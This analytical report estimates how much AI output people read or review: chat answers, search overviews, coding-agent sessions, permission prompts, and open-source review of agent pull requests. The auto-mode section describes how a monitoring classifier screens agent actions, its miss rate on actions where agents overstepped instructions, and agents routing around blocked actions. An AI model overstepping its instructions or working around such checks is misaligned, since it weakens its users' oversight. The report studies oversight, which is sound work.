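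Anthropic's categories describe how people divide the work with the model, so the automated share can be high whether people read the outputs carefully or not at all. A person who asks for a more casual email has almost certainly looked at the first draft, yet the conversation counts as automated. So does a program that sends 10,000 invoices to a model and puts the answers straight into a database.

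The shares are also based on conversation counts, and conversations vary widely in length. According to Anthropic, work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. One app conversation therefore uses as many tokens as at least 15 explanations. Anthropic also found that people give the model more freedom in the kinds of work that use more tokens. If half of all conversations were automated and each used three times as many tokens as the others, automated conversations would account for 75% of the tokens.

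Message counts have the opposite problem, because they understate delegated work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Moving that work to Claude Code would cut user messages by more than 90% without reducing the number of articles.

### Google's tokens by origin

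Google's May 2026 figures provide the best available breakdown of a large total by origin, but they separate only API use from everything else. The API processes 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 27 trillion a day. If Google's daily total of 107 trillion still includes the API, as it did in 2025, about 80 trillion come from other sources.

Some commentators treat these numbers as a comparison between consumers and businesses. Sina's *AI C端用量远大于B端？* (2026), whose title asks whether consumers use much more AI than businesses do, assigns all 107 trillion tokens to the Gemini app and compares them with 27 trillion for the API. This counts the API's tokens twice. It also credits the app with tokens used by search, email, documents and Google's own programmers.

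Even the remaining 80 trillion is far too much for the app alone. That would be about 89,000 tokens a day for each of the app's 900 million monthly users, including people who opened it only once that month. If they sent 3.6 messages a day, as ChatGPT's weekly users did in mid-2025, each message would need about 25,000 tokens, four times the average request on OpenRouter, where programmers send large amounts of code. Long documents and videos could raise the app's average, but probably not that far.

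It is less clear whether the 27 trillion includes traffic from Google's own products. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* that a significant part of the API figure comes from Google sending its own search and office-software requests through Gemini, but his only evidence is the size of the number and Pichai's announcement of it.

Google's API token figure probably covers only outside customers. In October 2025, Pichai described the API tokens as coming from "direct API use by our customers", and he used almost the same words in April 2026. The May and July announcements mention only "our model APIs", which could include internal use. But in July, Pichai compared the new rate of 22 billion tokens a minute with 16 billion a quarter earlier, the figure he had attributed to customers in April. This comparison suggests that the July figure also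 covers only customers, unless Google changed the definition without mentioning it.

That would put outside software at about a quarter of Google's processed tokens in May 2026. That quarter includes chatbots whose users read the replies, and the rest includes search summaries that people scroll past, so the split doesn't separate read text from unread text.

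## Do people read the answers they get in chat and search?

A person who asks a chatbot a question is usually waiting at the screen when the answer arrives, so someone is more likely to read a chat answer than most other AI outputs. Search engines show AI summaries whether or not people want them. Studies that tracked eyes, cursors and clicks in both settings suggest that people look at nearly all chat answers and most search summaries, but often stop reading well before the end.

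### Eye tracking and long reports

The most direct evidence for chat comes from tracking people's eyes with webcams. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to question chatbots about topics they had picked from a list. During 1,336 tasks, software estimated about ten times a second where each worker was looking and which character of the answer was at that spot.

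The workers gave the early part of an answer more attention than the rest. They soon finished short answers and went back over them. They moved through longer answers more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Individuals differed a lot, though. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer at all.

Ordinary users probably read less than these workers did. The workers had to ask at least three questions about each topic, spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation, and rate every answer before asking the next question. The researchers also dropped 24 of the original 83 workers after checks that included how much of the answers each had viewed, so some of the least attentive readers are missing. But those 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks, so including them would lower the share of tasks with a reader by less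 than ten percentage points, even if none of them read anything.

Logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI, cover much longer answers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses 258,935 queries made to Asta's two tools between February and August 2025. One of them, ScholarQA, writes a report in several sections. Users see only the title and a one-sentence summary of each section until they click to open it, so the logs record which sections they could have read.

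ScholarQA's users skipped the introduction 43% of the time, so they read at most 57% of the reports in full. The limit is lower if the 43% excludes reports in which users opened no sections, but it isn't clear whether it does. Users opened the second section most often and each later section less often than the one before. They usually stopped between the second section and the fifth. About half of the users went back to an earlier report, typically hours later, so counting only first visits would understate how much they read.

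Because people read less of long answers, the share of answers they read in full can be much higher than the share of words they read. Suppose someone receives nine answers of 50 words and one of 1,000 words, and reads all the short ones and the first 200 words of the long one. They have read 90% of the answers in full, but only about 45% of the words.

### What a follow-up or a copied passage proves

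Most chat logs don't include eye-tracking data, so researchers have to infer whether people read an answer from what they do next. A follow-up message is good evidence of reading if it responds to something in the answer. "Make the second paragraph friendlier" shows that the person saw the second paragraph. "What about Portugal?" is weaker evidence, because someone could ask it without reading the answer.

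*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled 74 conversations from LMSYS, a public collection of chatbot logs, and found that the user's second message gave feedback on the first answer in 43 of them (58%). The conversations came from an earlier set of feedback annotations, so the 58% isn't a rate for ordinary use. It also excludes conversations that had no second message.

A person can also read an answer and then ignore it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of health chatbots, reports that only 1 of 10 participants in one round directly answered the assistant's questions, whereas nearly everyone had done so in an earlier round. One participant explained that they took the questions as something to think about. That person had evidently read the questions, but someone reading the log would see only a change of subject.

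When people don't reply to an answer, it is hard to tell whether they read it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. Visitors asked a second question in 22% of conversations. In the rest, they may have found what they needed in the first answers or left without reading them.

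The follow-up rate also depends on how fast the models are. Each time the wait for the first answers doubled, the chance of a second question fell by 1.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies in WildChat and also found that users were less likely to continue after a slow reply. Some people therefore stop asking questions just because they are tired of waiting.

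The 22% doesn't show how many visitors stopped an answer midway, asked for a new version or closed the page early. Counts of those actions would be more useful, because someone who stops an answer has probably looked at it, and someone who closes the page may never see the end. Without those counts, any estimate of how many answers are abandoned is a guess.

Even a vote is weak evidence of careful reading. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer when a visitor asked a question that the same model had already answered. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, while a replay usually appeared in full in under a second. Chen and colleagues found 265 answers that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, these answers won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also less likely to call the replayed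 version complete and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect.

People may skim a block of text that appears all at once, or they may read it properly but assume that less work went into it. The data can't separate these explanations. A visitor who votes has probably looked at the answers, but the vote doesn't show how much they read.

Copying a passage seems like stronger evidence that a person has read it, since they have chosen to use the text. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TraceMind*, tested how well people knew what was in their own drafts. They asked 62 people aged 18 to 30 to write an announcement or an advertisement for a roommate with the help of GPT-5.4. Participants could copy text from the chat into an editor beside it and revise it there. Immediately after submitting the final draft, they answered multiple-choice questions about facts in it.

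Participants got 881 of 1,187 questions right, or 74%. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If *p* is the share of facts participants recognised and they guessed the rest, then *p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.742, which makes *p* about 66%. By this estimate, they didn't recognise about a third of the facts in a text they had just finished.

They may have read some of those facts and forgotten them, and they may have recognised others because they had supplied them in their own prompts. So the 66% figure shows that people can put a chatbot's text into their finished work without taking all of it in, but it doesn't measure how much they read. Someone who copies a selected sentence has probably read at least part of it, while someone who presses a button to copy the whole answer may have read only the first line.

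### Clicks on AI search summaries

The best-known figures on AI search summaries concern clicks. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing logs from 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

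A click rate doesn't measure how many people read the summary. Someone who reads all of it and is satisfied has no reason to click on anything, while someone who ignores it and goes straight to the first result does click. The logs contain only the address of the next page, so using clicks as the test would count the first person as a non-reader and the second as a reader.

The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't measure how many clicks the summaries prevent. Google showed a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two, and people may be less likely to click after a long question anyway. Pew Research Center also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some people may have seen different text in March, or no summary.

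Pew found that the median summary was 67 words long, which takes about 17 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute.

### How long people look at AI search summaries

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) measured where 36 people looked as they each viewed copies of Google results pages for ten searches in a Melbourne laboratory in late 2025. They looked at a page for an average of 46 seconds, spending 27 of those seconds on the AI Overview and 15 on the ordinary results, even though the ordinary results contained 2.8 times as many words.

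Participants spent an average of 170 milliseconds on each word of the overview. Reading at 240 words a minute takes 250 milliseconds per word, so they spent about two thirds of the time needed for a full reading. They may have read two thirds of the words or skimmed them all. The time also varied widely between people. A participant one standard deviation below the average spent about a quarter of the time needed, while one a standard deviation above it had time to read everything and reread some of it.

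These participants had a set task and nothing else to do, and most of them had a postgraduate degree. People searching at home are probably less patient.

Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026) covers ordinary searches. Search analyst Eric Van Buskirk used US cursor records from February and March 2026 to estimate how many people were still active on the results page at three-second intervals. When the page had an AI Overview, the estimates were similar for all five types of search he compared, including shopping and video searches.

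In the laboratory, the overview took up about 60% of the time people spent on the page. If that share also holds at home, someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 2.4 words of the overview for every second on the page. The last two columns below assume this share and reading speed.

| Time since the page appeared | People still active, by type of search | Overview words they could have read | Share of a 67-word overview |
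|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 92–93% | 7 | 11% |
| 9 seconds | 68–73% | 22 | 32% |
| 15 seconds | 52–59% | 36 | 54% |
| 21 seconds | 42–49% | 50 | 75% |

On these figures, fewer than half of people stay long enough to read three quarters of a typical overview. Reading all of it would take 28 seconds on the page. If people looking for information kept leaving at the rate of the last three seconds measured, about 36% would still be there after 28 seconds.

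The records fit the idea that many people read Google's overviews. Among people looking for information, 45% were still active after 21 seconds when there was an overview, compared with 22% when there wasn't. But some of that gap may exist because Google shows overviews for questions that take longer to answer. The records also come from users of a marketing software company, who may search differently from other people.

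Scrolling data suggest that people read less. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* analysed screen recordings of 70 American searchers, who encountered an overview about 400 times. Among people who looked at the overview for at least five seconds, the median scroll depth was 30%, and 86% of participants skimmed. The scrolling figures exclude people who ignored the overview. But scroll depth is zero for someone who reads only the text visible without scrolling, so a person who scrolled 30% of the way may have seen more than 30% of the words.

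The study also has an arithmetic error. Its average scroll depth of 75% is impossible with a median of 30%, because the average would be only 65% even if half the people stopped at 30% and all the others reached the bottom. Companies that sell search marketing sponsored the work, and Van Buskirk directed it too, so it isn't a fully independent check on his cursor study.

These results don't show whether people read the summaries that phones, email programs and meeting software produce unasked. A notification summary may be on the screen for a second while the phone's owner looks for something else. A meeting summary may sit unopened in an inbox. A count of openings would set an upper limit on the number of readers, but the search studies don't include one.

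### Ranges for chat and search

The ranges below are shares of chat answers and of AI search summaries, not of words. "Partly read" includes everything people read in full. All six ranges are assumptions, although measurements limit some of them.

The estimate that people read at least part of 85% to 98% of chat answers is based on the webcam study and allows for ordinary users being less attentive than paid workers. ChatGPT handles perhaps 4.3 billion messages a day, so the difference between 85% and 98% is about 560 million answers a day. The range for answers read in full is much wider because it depends on length. Many chat answers are short enough to finish in a few seconds, but even the researchers using ScholarQA did not open the introduction in many reports.

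For search, the upper limit on the share of overviews read in part comes from the 92% or 93% of people still active after three seconds. The lower limit is close to the share still active after 15 seconds, which is long enough to read about half of a typical overview. The upper limit on the share read in full comes from the people still active after 21 seconds. The lower limit of 10% is a guess that allows for the possibility that most people who stay are skimming the overview or reading other results.

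| Output | Level of exposure | Range | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Displayed | 95–100% | Assumed, because the person is usually waiting |
| Chat answer | Partly read | 85–98% | Assumed, guided by measured gaze |
| Chat answer | Read in full | 25–70% | Assumed, guided by gaze and by measured use of long reports |
| AI search summary | Displayed, at least the top | 90–100% | Assumed, because some people leave almost at once |
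| AI search summary | Partly read | 50–90% | Assumed, within limits from measured time on the page |
| AI search summary | Read in full | 10–45% | Assumed, with an upper limit from measured time on the page |

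## How much of an agent's work does its user see?

A chatbot's user waits for one answer, but an agent may search files, run commands and rewrite code for several minutes before it has anything to report. Most of what it generates along the way goes to other software. The user can follow some of it on the screen and may have to approve some steps, but can do so without reading them.

### One task from instruction to summary

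The table lists what an agent produces in a task like the invented bug fix, from its plan to its closing summary. The middle column shows what commonly appears on the user's screen, though this varies with the product and its settings. The last column describes Claude Code and draws on Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| What the task produces | What the user usually sees | Does the step need permission? |
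|---|---|---|
| A plan | All of it, if the user asked for a plan | No, but the user can ask to approve the plan first |
| Reasoning | Nothing, or a summary | No |
| A request to read or search files | A line naming the file or search | No |
| The contents of those files | A few lines or a count, with the rest a click away | No |
| An edit to a file in the project | The changed lines | Yes in manual mode, no in auto mode |
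| A command, such as running the tests | The command and a shortened result | Yes in manual mode; in auto mode, software decides |
| A closing summary | All of it | No |

If 63% of the output is reasoning, as it may be on OpenRouter, about 11,000 of the 30,000 tokens generated for the bug fix are left for the user to read. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 35 minutes, while reading the 200-word summary would take 50 seconds.

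Real sessions also produce more than most people would read while they work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to an average of 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, reading that output would take 10 minutes per prompt, or about 40 minutes per session.

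Expert users have even more to read. A typical prompt produced about 600 words in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 3,200 in sessions where the user seemed to be an expert.

### Permission prompts and automatic approval

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users who tire of this can write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, or turn the prompts off altogether.

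In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 or more. Anthropic describes this as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who dislike the tool may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

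Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with automated screening. File reads and edits inside the project proceed without screening. A second model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision.

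The check has two stages. A fast filter first flags or passes each action, and the model then reasons only about the flagged ones. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The two stages together also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job rather than asking a person. Claude Code goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process stops instead.

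On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though people who had chosen another setting could keep it. The figures for manual approval therefore cover a way of working that Anthropic has since made optional for most subscribers.

### Why approval is weak evidence of reading

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. The company's earlier article on auto mode gave 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests many people click through by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. If 3% of commands deserve refusal, a user who reads every prompt and judges it perfectly will approve 97%, the same rate as a user who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random.

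To test whether users refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The share of testers who read the command may be higher than 13.6%, because some could have read it and approved it anyway. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing there could do much harm. The share who read it would be 13.6% if every reader refused and about 27% if only half did.

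Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands were no less dangerous later on, so poor judgement alone wouldn't explain the drop. Fading attention would, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful from the start. Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change, but the result makes it hard to believe that most people read each prompt closely.

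People seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some may have changed their minds about the task, but people who reject a plan have usually read some of it. Plans are also short and come up once or twice in a session, while permission prompts can number in the hundreds.

Anthropic has a much looser measure for agents that other companies build on its API. It examined 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a tool) and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 80% appeared to have some kind of safeguard. A person in the loop may not have seen that particular call, so 73% is better treated as a generous upper limit on the share of actions that somebody watched. At least 27%, or about 270,000 calls, had no visible human involvement.

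### Stepping in when needed

Someone who stops approving each step may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one prompt), compared with about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users have probably moved from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

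If interruptions are independent, which they probably aren't, a 5% chance of interruption per turn gives a 19% chance of at least one in a four-turn session, and a 9% chance gives 31%. That is a fair amount of intervention, which suggests that some users are watching the agent work.

OpenAI's researchers step in even more on long tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September account of how its staff use agents, reports that they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

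Anthropic's data on who makes decisions also fit this explanation. In Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. If the commands are mostly routine, it makes sense for users to read the plan and skip the commands.

But stepping in works only if the user notices the problem. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, long enough to read 180 words, while the average turn produces 2,400 words. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a few long turns raise the average, but someone watching live clearly leaves much of the text unread. They may notice a failed test or an unexpected folder name, but they are less likely to notice a wrong condition in the middle of a changed file.

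The longest turns are even harder to watch. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A person who interrupts after half an hour may be responding to a message or a rising bill, so an interruption is better evidence that they were paying attention at that moment than that they had been reading the output until then.

Users who read fewer of an agent's commands don't necessarily get worse results. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is suggestive at best, because flagged sessions aren't typical and people may choose different modes for different work.

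### Reading the finished code

A developer can approve every command without scrutiny and still read the finished code carefully. Anthropic lets auto mode edit project files without a check partly because developers can review the changes afterwards in version control, the system that records each change to a project. Nuro, a self-driving company, has agents work overnight and leave finished changes for engineers to review in the morning. These arrangements let people read the code, but they don't show how much of it anyone reads.

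Anthropic's session data don't record whether users read the output either, but they show how people can finish a coding task without reading it. The company counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence for it. Evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's explicit confirmation counts, and none of these requires the user to open a file.

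People outside software occupations do nearly as well with coding agents as programmers do. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by people in software-related jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else. A lawyer, for example, might have Claude write a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts. She can test it on contracts she knows well, perhaps better than a programmer could, but she may not be able to read the script. If more people who can't read code use coding agents, the share of code read by the person who requested it will probably fall, even if programmers' habits stay the same.

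Programmers also have more code to read. At business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more sets of code changes to be included in a project. If the sets are no shorter than before, these users must read that much more code, read a smaller share of it, or leave more of the reading to colleagues.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company criticised their agents' judgement and the amount of "AI slop". The researchers had evidently read some of the agents' output, but their complaints don't show how much.

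Some unread code has no consequences, because agents write trial versions, temporary scripts and fixes that fail. A developer who reads only the final version may see a small part of what the agent wrote and still read everything that matters. Anthropic can't tell whether people later use or discard the code from a session.

### Agents that work while the user is away

The 400,000 sessions are all interactive, so they leave out agents that run without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says such agents account for a substantial share of Claude Code's activity.

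In one extreme case, Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent OpenClaw, ran 100 copies of OpenAI's Codex at once for 30 days, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. That is about 84,000 requests a day for each member of his three-person team, or nearly three a second over an eight-hour day. Nobody can read that fast, so the team must rely on what the agents or other software show them.

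OpenAI has since brought background work to a wider public with dots, personal agents it launched on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, calls them the company's biggest consumer bet. 凤凰网 reports that each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can work on several projects at once without the user directing each step. When the user isn't using it, the dot looks for ways to help. While doing so, it can read the user's connected apps but can't send messages or change anything in them.

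OpenAI's launch film shows dots asking for approval before they take important steps. The user can also open a dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. But much of the product's appeal is that people don't have to look. One user in the film says her dot goes through what came in overnight each morning and alerts her only to what is urgent.

If a dot goes through 200 messages overnight and mentions four, its user reads four short notes, and its decisions to leave out the other 196 go unread. She can judge whether the four were worth her time, but to find out whether the dot should have mentioned a fifth, she would have to go through the rest herself.

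Scheduled tasks can also keep producing output that nobody opens, like the manager's digest of complaints. Teams using ChatGPT can set up a weekly project report, or have the software act whenever a new email or Slack message arrives. They can also attach a standing instruction to a shared page, such as one to check a Slack channel every day and add any findings to the page.

Some of OpenAI's new products leave even less to read. Its meeting tool deletes the recording once it has written the notes, so nobody can later check the notes against what people said. Its Decisions API picks from a fixed list of options, such as approving or rejecting a request, in a fraction of a second. The output may be a single word that goes straight to another program.

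### How long would $2,400 worth of output take to read?

In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the list prices an outside customer would pay. The Rundown AI takes this figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to the September account. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

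Converting dollars to tokens requires token prices and the ratio of input to output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's prices per million tokens as $1 for repeated input, $12.50 for new input that the service stores for reuse, and $50 for output. For the ratio, DoiT, a cloud-services company, cites a model of a typical 50-turn coding session with about a million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. A reasonable guess is that about 95% of that input is repeated, as in the invented bug fix.

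One such session then costs:

- $0.95 for 950,000 tokens of repeated input
- $0.63 for 50,000 tokens of new input
- $2.00 for 40,000 tokens of output

A session costs about $3.58 in total, so $2,400 pays for about 670 sessions. These generate 27 million tokens, or about 20 million words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take 1,400 hours.

Other assumptions give very different results. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra for every kind of token on OpenAI's price list, so the same money buys five times as much text. With a higher ratio of input to output, the same money buys less output. The last row of the table uses a ratio of about 760 to 1, from the Claude Opus period in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, and OpenAI's higher prices for such long inputs.

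| Model and mix | Generated tokens a day | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, 25 to 1, 95% repeated input | 134 million | 7,000 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 25 to 1, 95% repeated input | 27 million | 1,400 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 25 to 1, all input at the full $10 price | 8 million | 420 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 760 to 1, 95% repeated input | 1 million | 51 hours |

These numbers can be checked against how long agents run. In October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. 凤凰网 reports that the fastest version of Astra produces 300 tokens a second, up to eight times the standard speed, so the standard speed is about 38 tokens a second. An agent that wrote at that speed for 46 hours without a pause would generate about 6 million tokens, which would take a person 320 hours to read.

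So 1,400 hours is probably too high for Astra at standard speed, and 7,000 hours looks implausible unless Sol is much faster. A few heavy users can raise the average, so the median researcher's agents may also have run for less time than that. Agents also spend some of their time waiting for tools. Astra at standard speed could still account for the $2,400 if researchers' agents took in about 215 input tokens for every token they generated, a ratio between the two in the table.

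The dollar figure has also grown faster than the running time. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 a day, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By October spending had roughly quadrupled, but running time had less than doubled. The growth in spending is in line with the monthly doubling Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the extra money may have gone on more expensive models, faster service or longer inputs, none of which necessarily adds text to read.

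If a day's output takes 320 hours to read, a researcher who did nothing but read for eight hours would get through 2.5% of it. Leaving out reasoning, again taken as 63% of output, would cut the reading time to about 120 hours and raise the share to nearly 7%. Both percentages are generous upper limits, because most people read code more slowly than prose and researchers have other work to do.

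## How much do organisations review before AI output is used?

A programmer who does not read an AI agent's code may be relying on a colleague to read it, and many organisations have staff check AI-written text before a customer or patient sees it. Surveys have estimated how common these checks are, but records from software projects and hospitals are more informative because they show what people did with particular outputs.

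### What managers report

The best-known survey figures come from *The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. They show what respondents said about the "share of gen AI outputs reviewed before usage" at their organisations. McKinsey ran the survey online in July 2024 with 1,491 participants in 101 countries. It put this question only to those whose organisations regularly used generative AI, and excluded "don't know" answers. The split below comes from 830 respondents, with answers weighted by the size of each country's economy.

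| Share of AI output reviewed before use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 30% |
| 21–40% | 13% |
| 41–60% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 9% |
| 81–99% | 10% |
| 100% | 27% |

Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 55%. The true average of the answers must lie between 48% and 62%.

This figure is an average over organisations, so it could be very different from the share of all output that employees review. Suppose a law firm produces 1,000 AI drafts a month and reads every one, while a shop's chatbot sends a million replies and staff read 10% of them. The two organisations average 55%, but their employees read only about 10% of the combined output. Respondents in legal and other professional services were in fact much more likely than others to say that staff review everything.

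The question also counts a review by any employee. Someone who asks for a paragraph and looks it over before pasting it into a report has arguably reviewed it, so even among the 27%, a second person may not read the output.

Managers may not know how much their staff check. The 2024 respondents came from all levels, but McKinsey's survey tends to reach senior people. In the latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 44% of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own work were top executives, and only 13% had no managerial role. Top executives probably know the review policy better than they know whether employees follow it. Middle managers and the staff below them were also more likely to report some strain from AI, such as feeling overwhelmed by the volume of its output (47%, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers).

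The 2026 report has no new figures for the share of output reviewed. It instead covers whether the organisation has decided how and when outputs need human validation. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had decided that very few outputs need validation. The 2024 figures are therefore still McKinsey's latest on the share reviewed, and they predate most use of coding agents.

A survey of workers might better reflect actual practice. In January 2026, Connext Global surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at work, according to HR Dive. About half thought correcting AI output took as long as doing the task by hand, People Matters reported in *Around 50% say 'fixing' AI outputs takes as long*. If they are right, much of the time AI saves them comes from skipping the corrections, which is a reason to expect less review than the policy requires.

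### Agents' code in open-source projects

Programmers leave much better records. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. Other people can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes before somebody merges it into the project. Anyone can see this history in open-source projects, so researchers can count the reviews.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI tools, and 16% had some human participation.

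The 16% probably understates how often people looked, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, and the study counts that as no review. Many projects also review human work lightly. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests showed human participation, compared with 30.8% of people's.

In those projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% of the comments on people's pull requests.

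Review of agents' code has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests.

That fall doesn't necessarily mean that a second person now reads the code, because a review by whoever set the agent to work also counts. The table's figures for no review are well above 12% and 14% because it averages each project's percentage over the whole period, which gives small projects as much weight as large ones and includes the early months.

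| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person running the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the requester took part in about 25% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the agent is treated as the author, the person running it counts as an independent reader. Independent review of agents' code would then be 65.5%, higher than for human code. That measure is reasonable for finding out whether any person read the code, but the 25% figure is better for finding out whether an organisation has a second reader.

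Review rates are higher in the open-source projects of AI developers and other large organisations. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 224 such organisations up to June 2026, and counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of merged pull requests without detectable AI use had such a review. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

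The exception was a group of 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Some of the drop comes from changes in which projects were active, since the rate in a fixed set of projects was about 40%. These accounts produce a lot of code, so the average review rate per programmer can be high even when much of the code is never read by a second person.

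Reviewers also leave fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures suggests that each contributor's code attracts 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before, and that reviewers are working about as hard as they used to on nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an overall rate.

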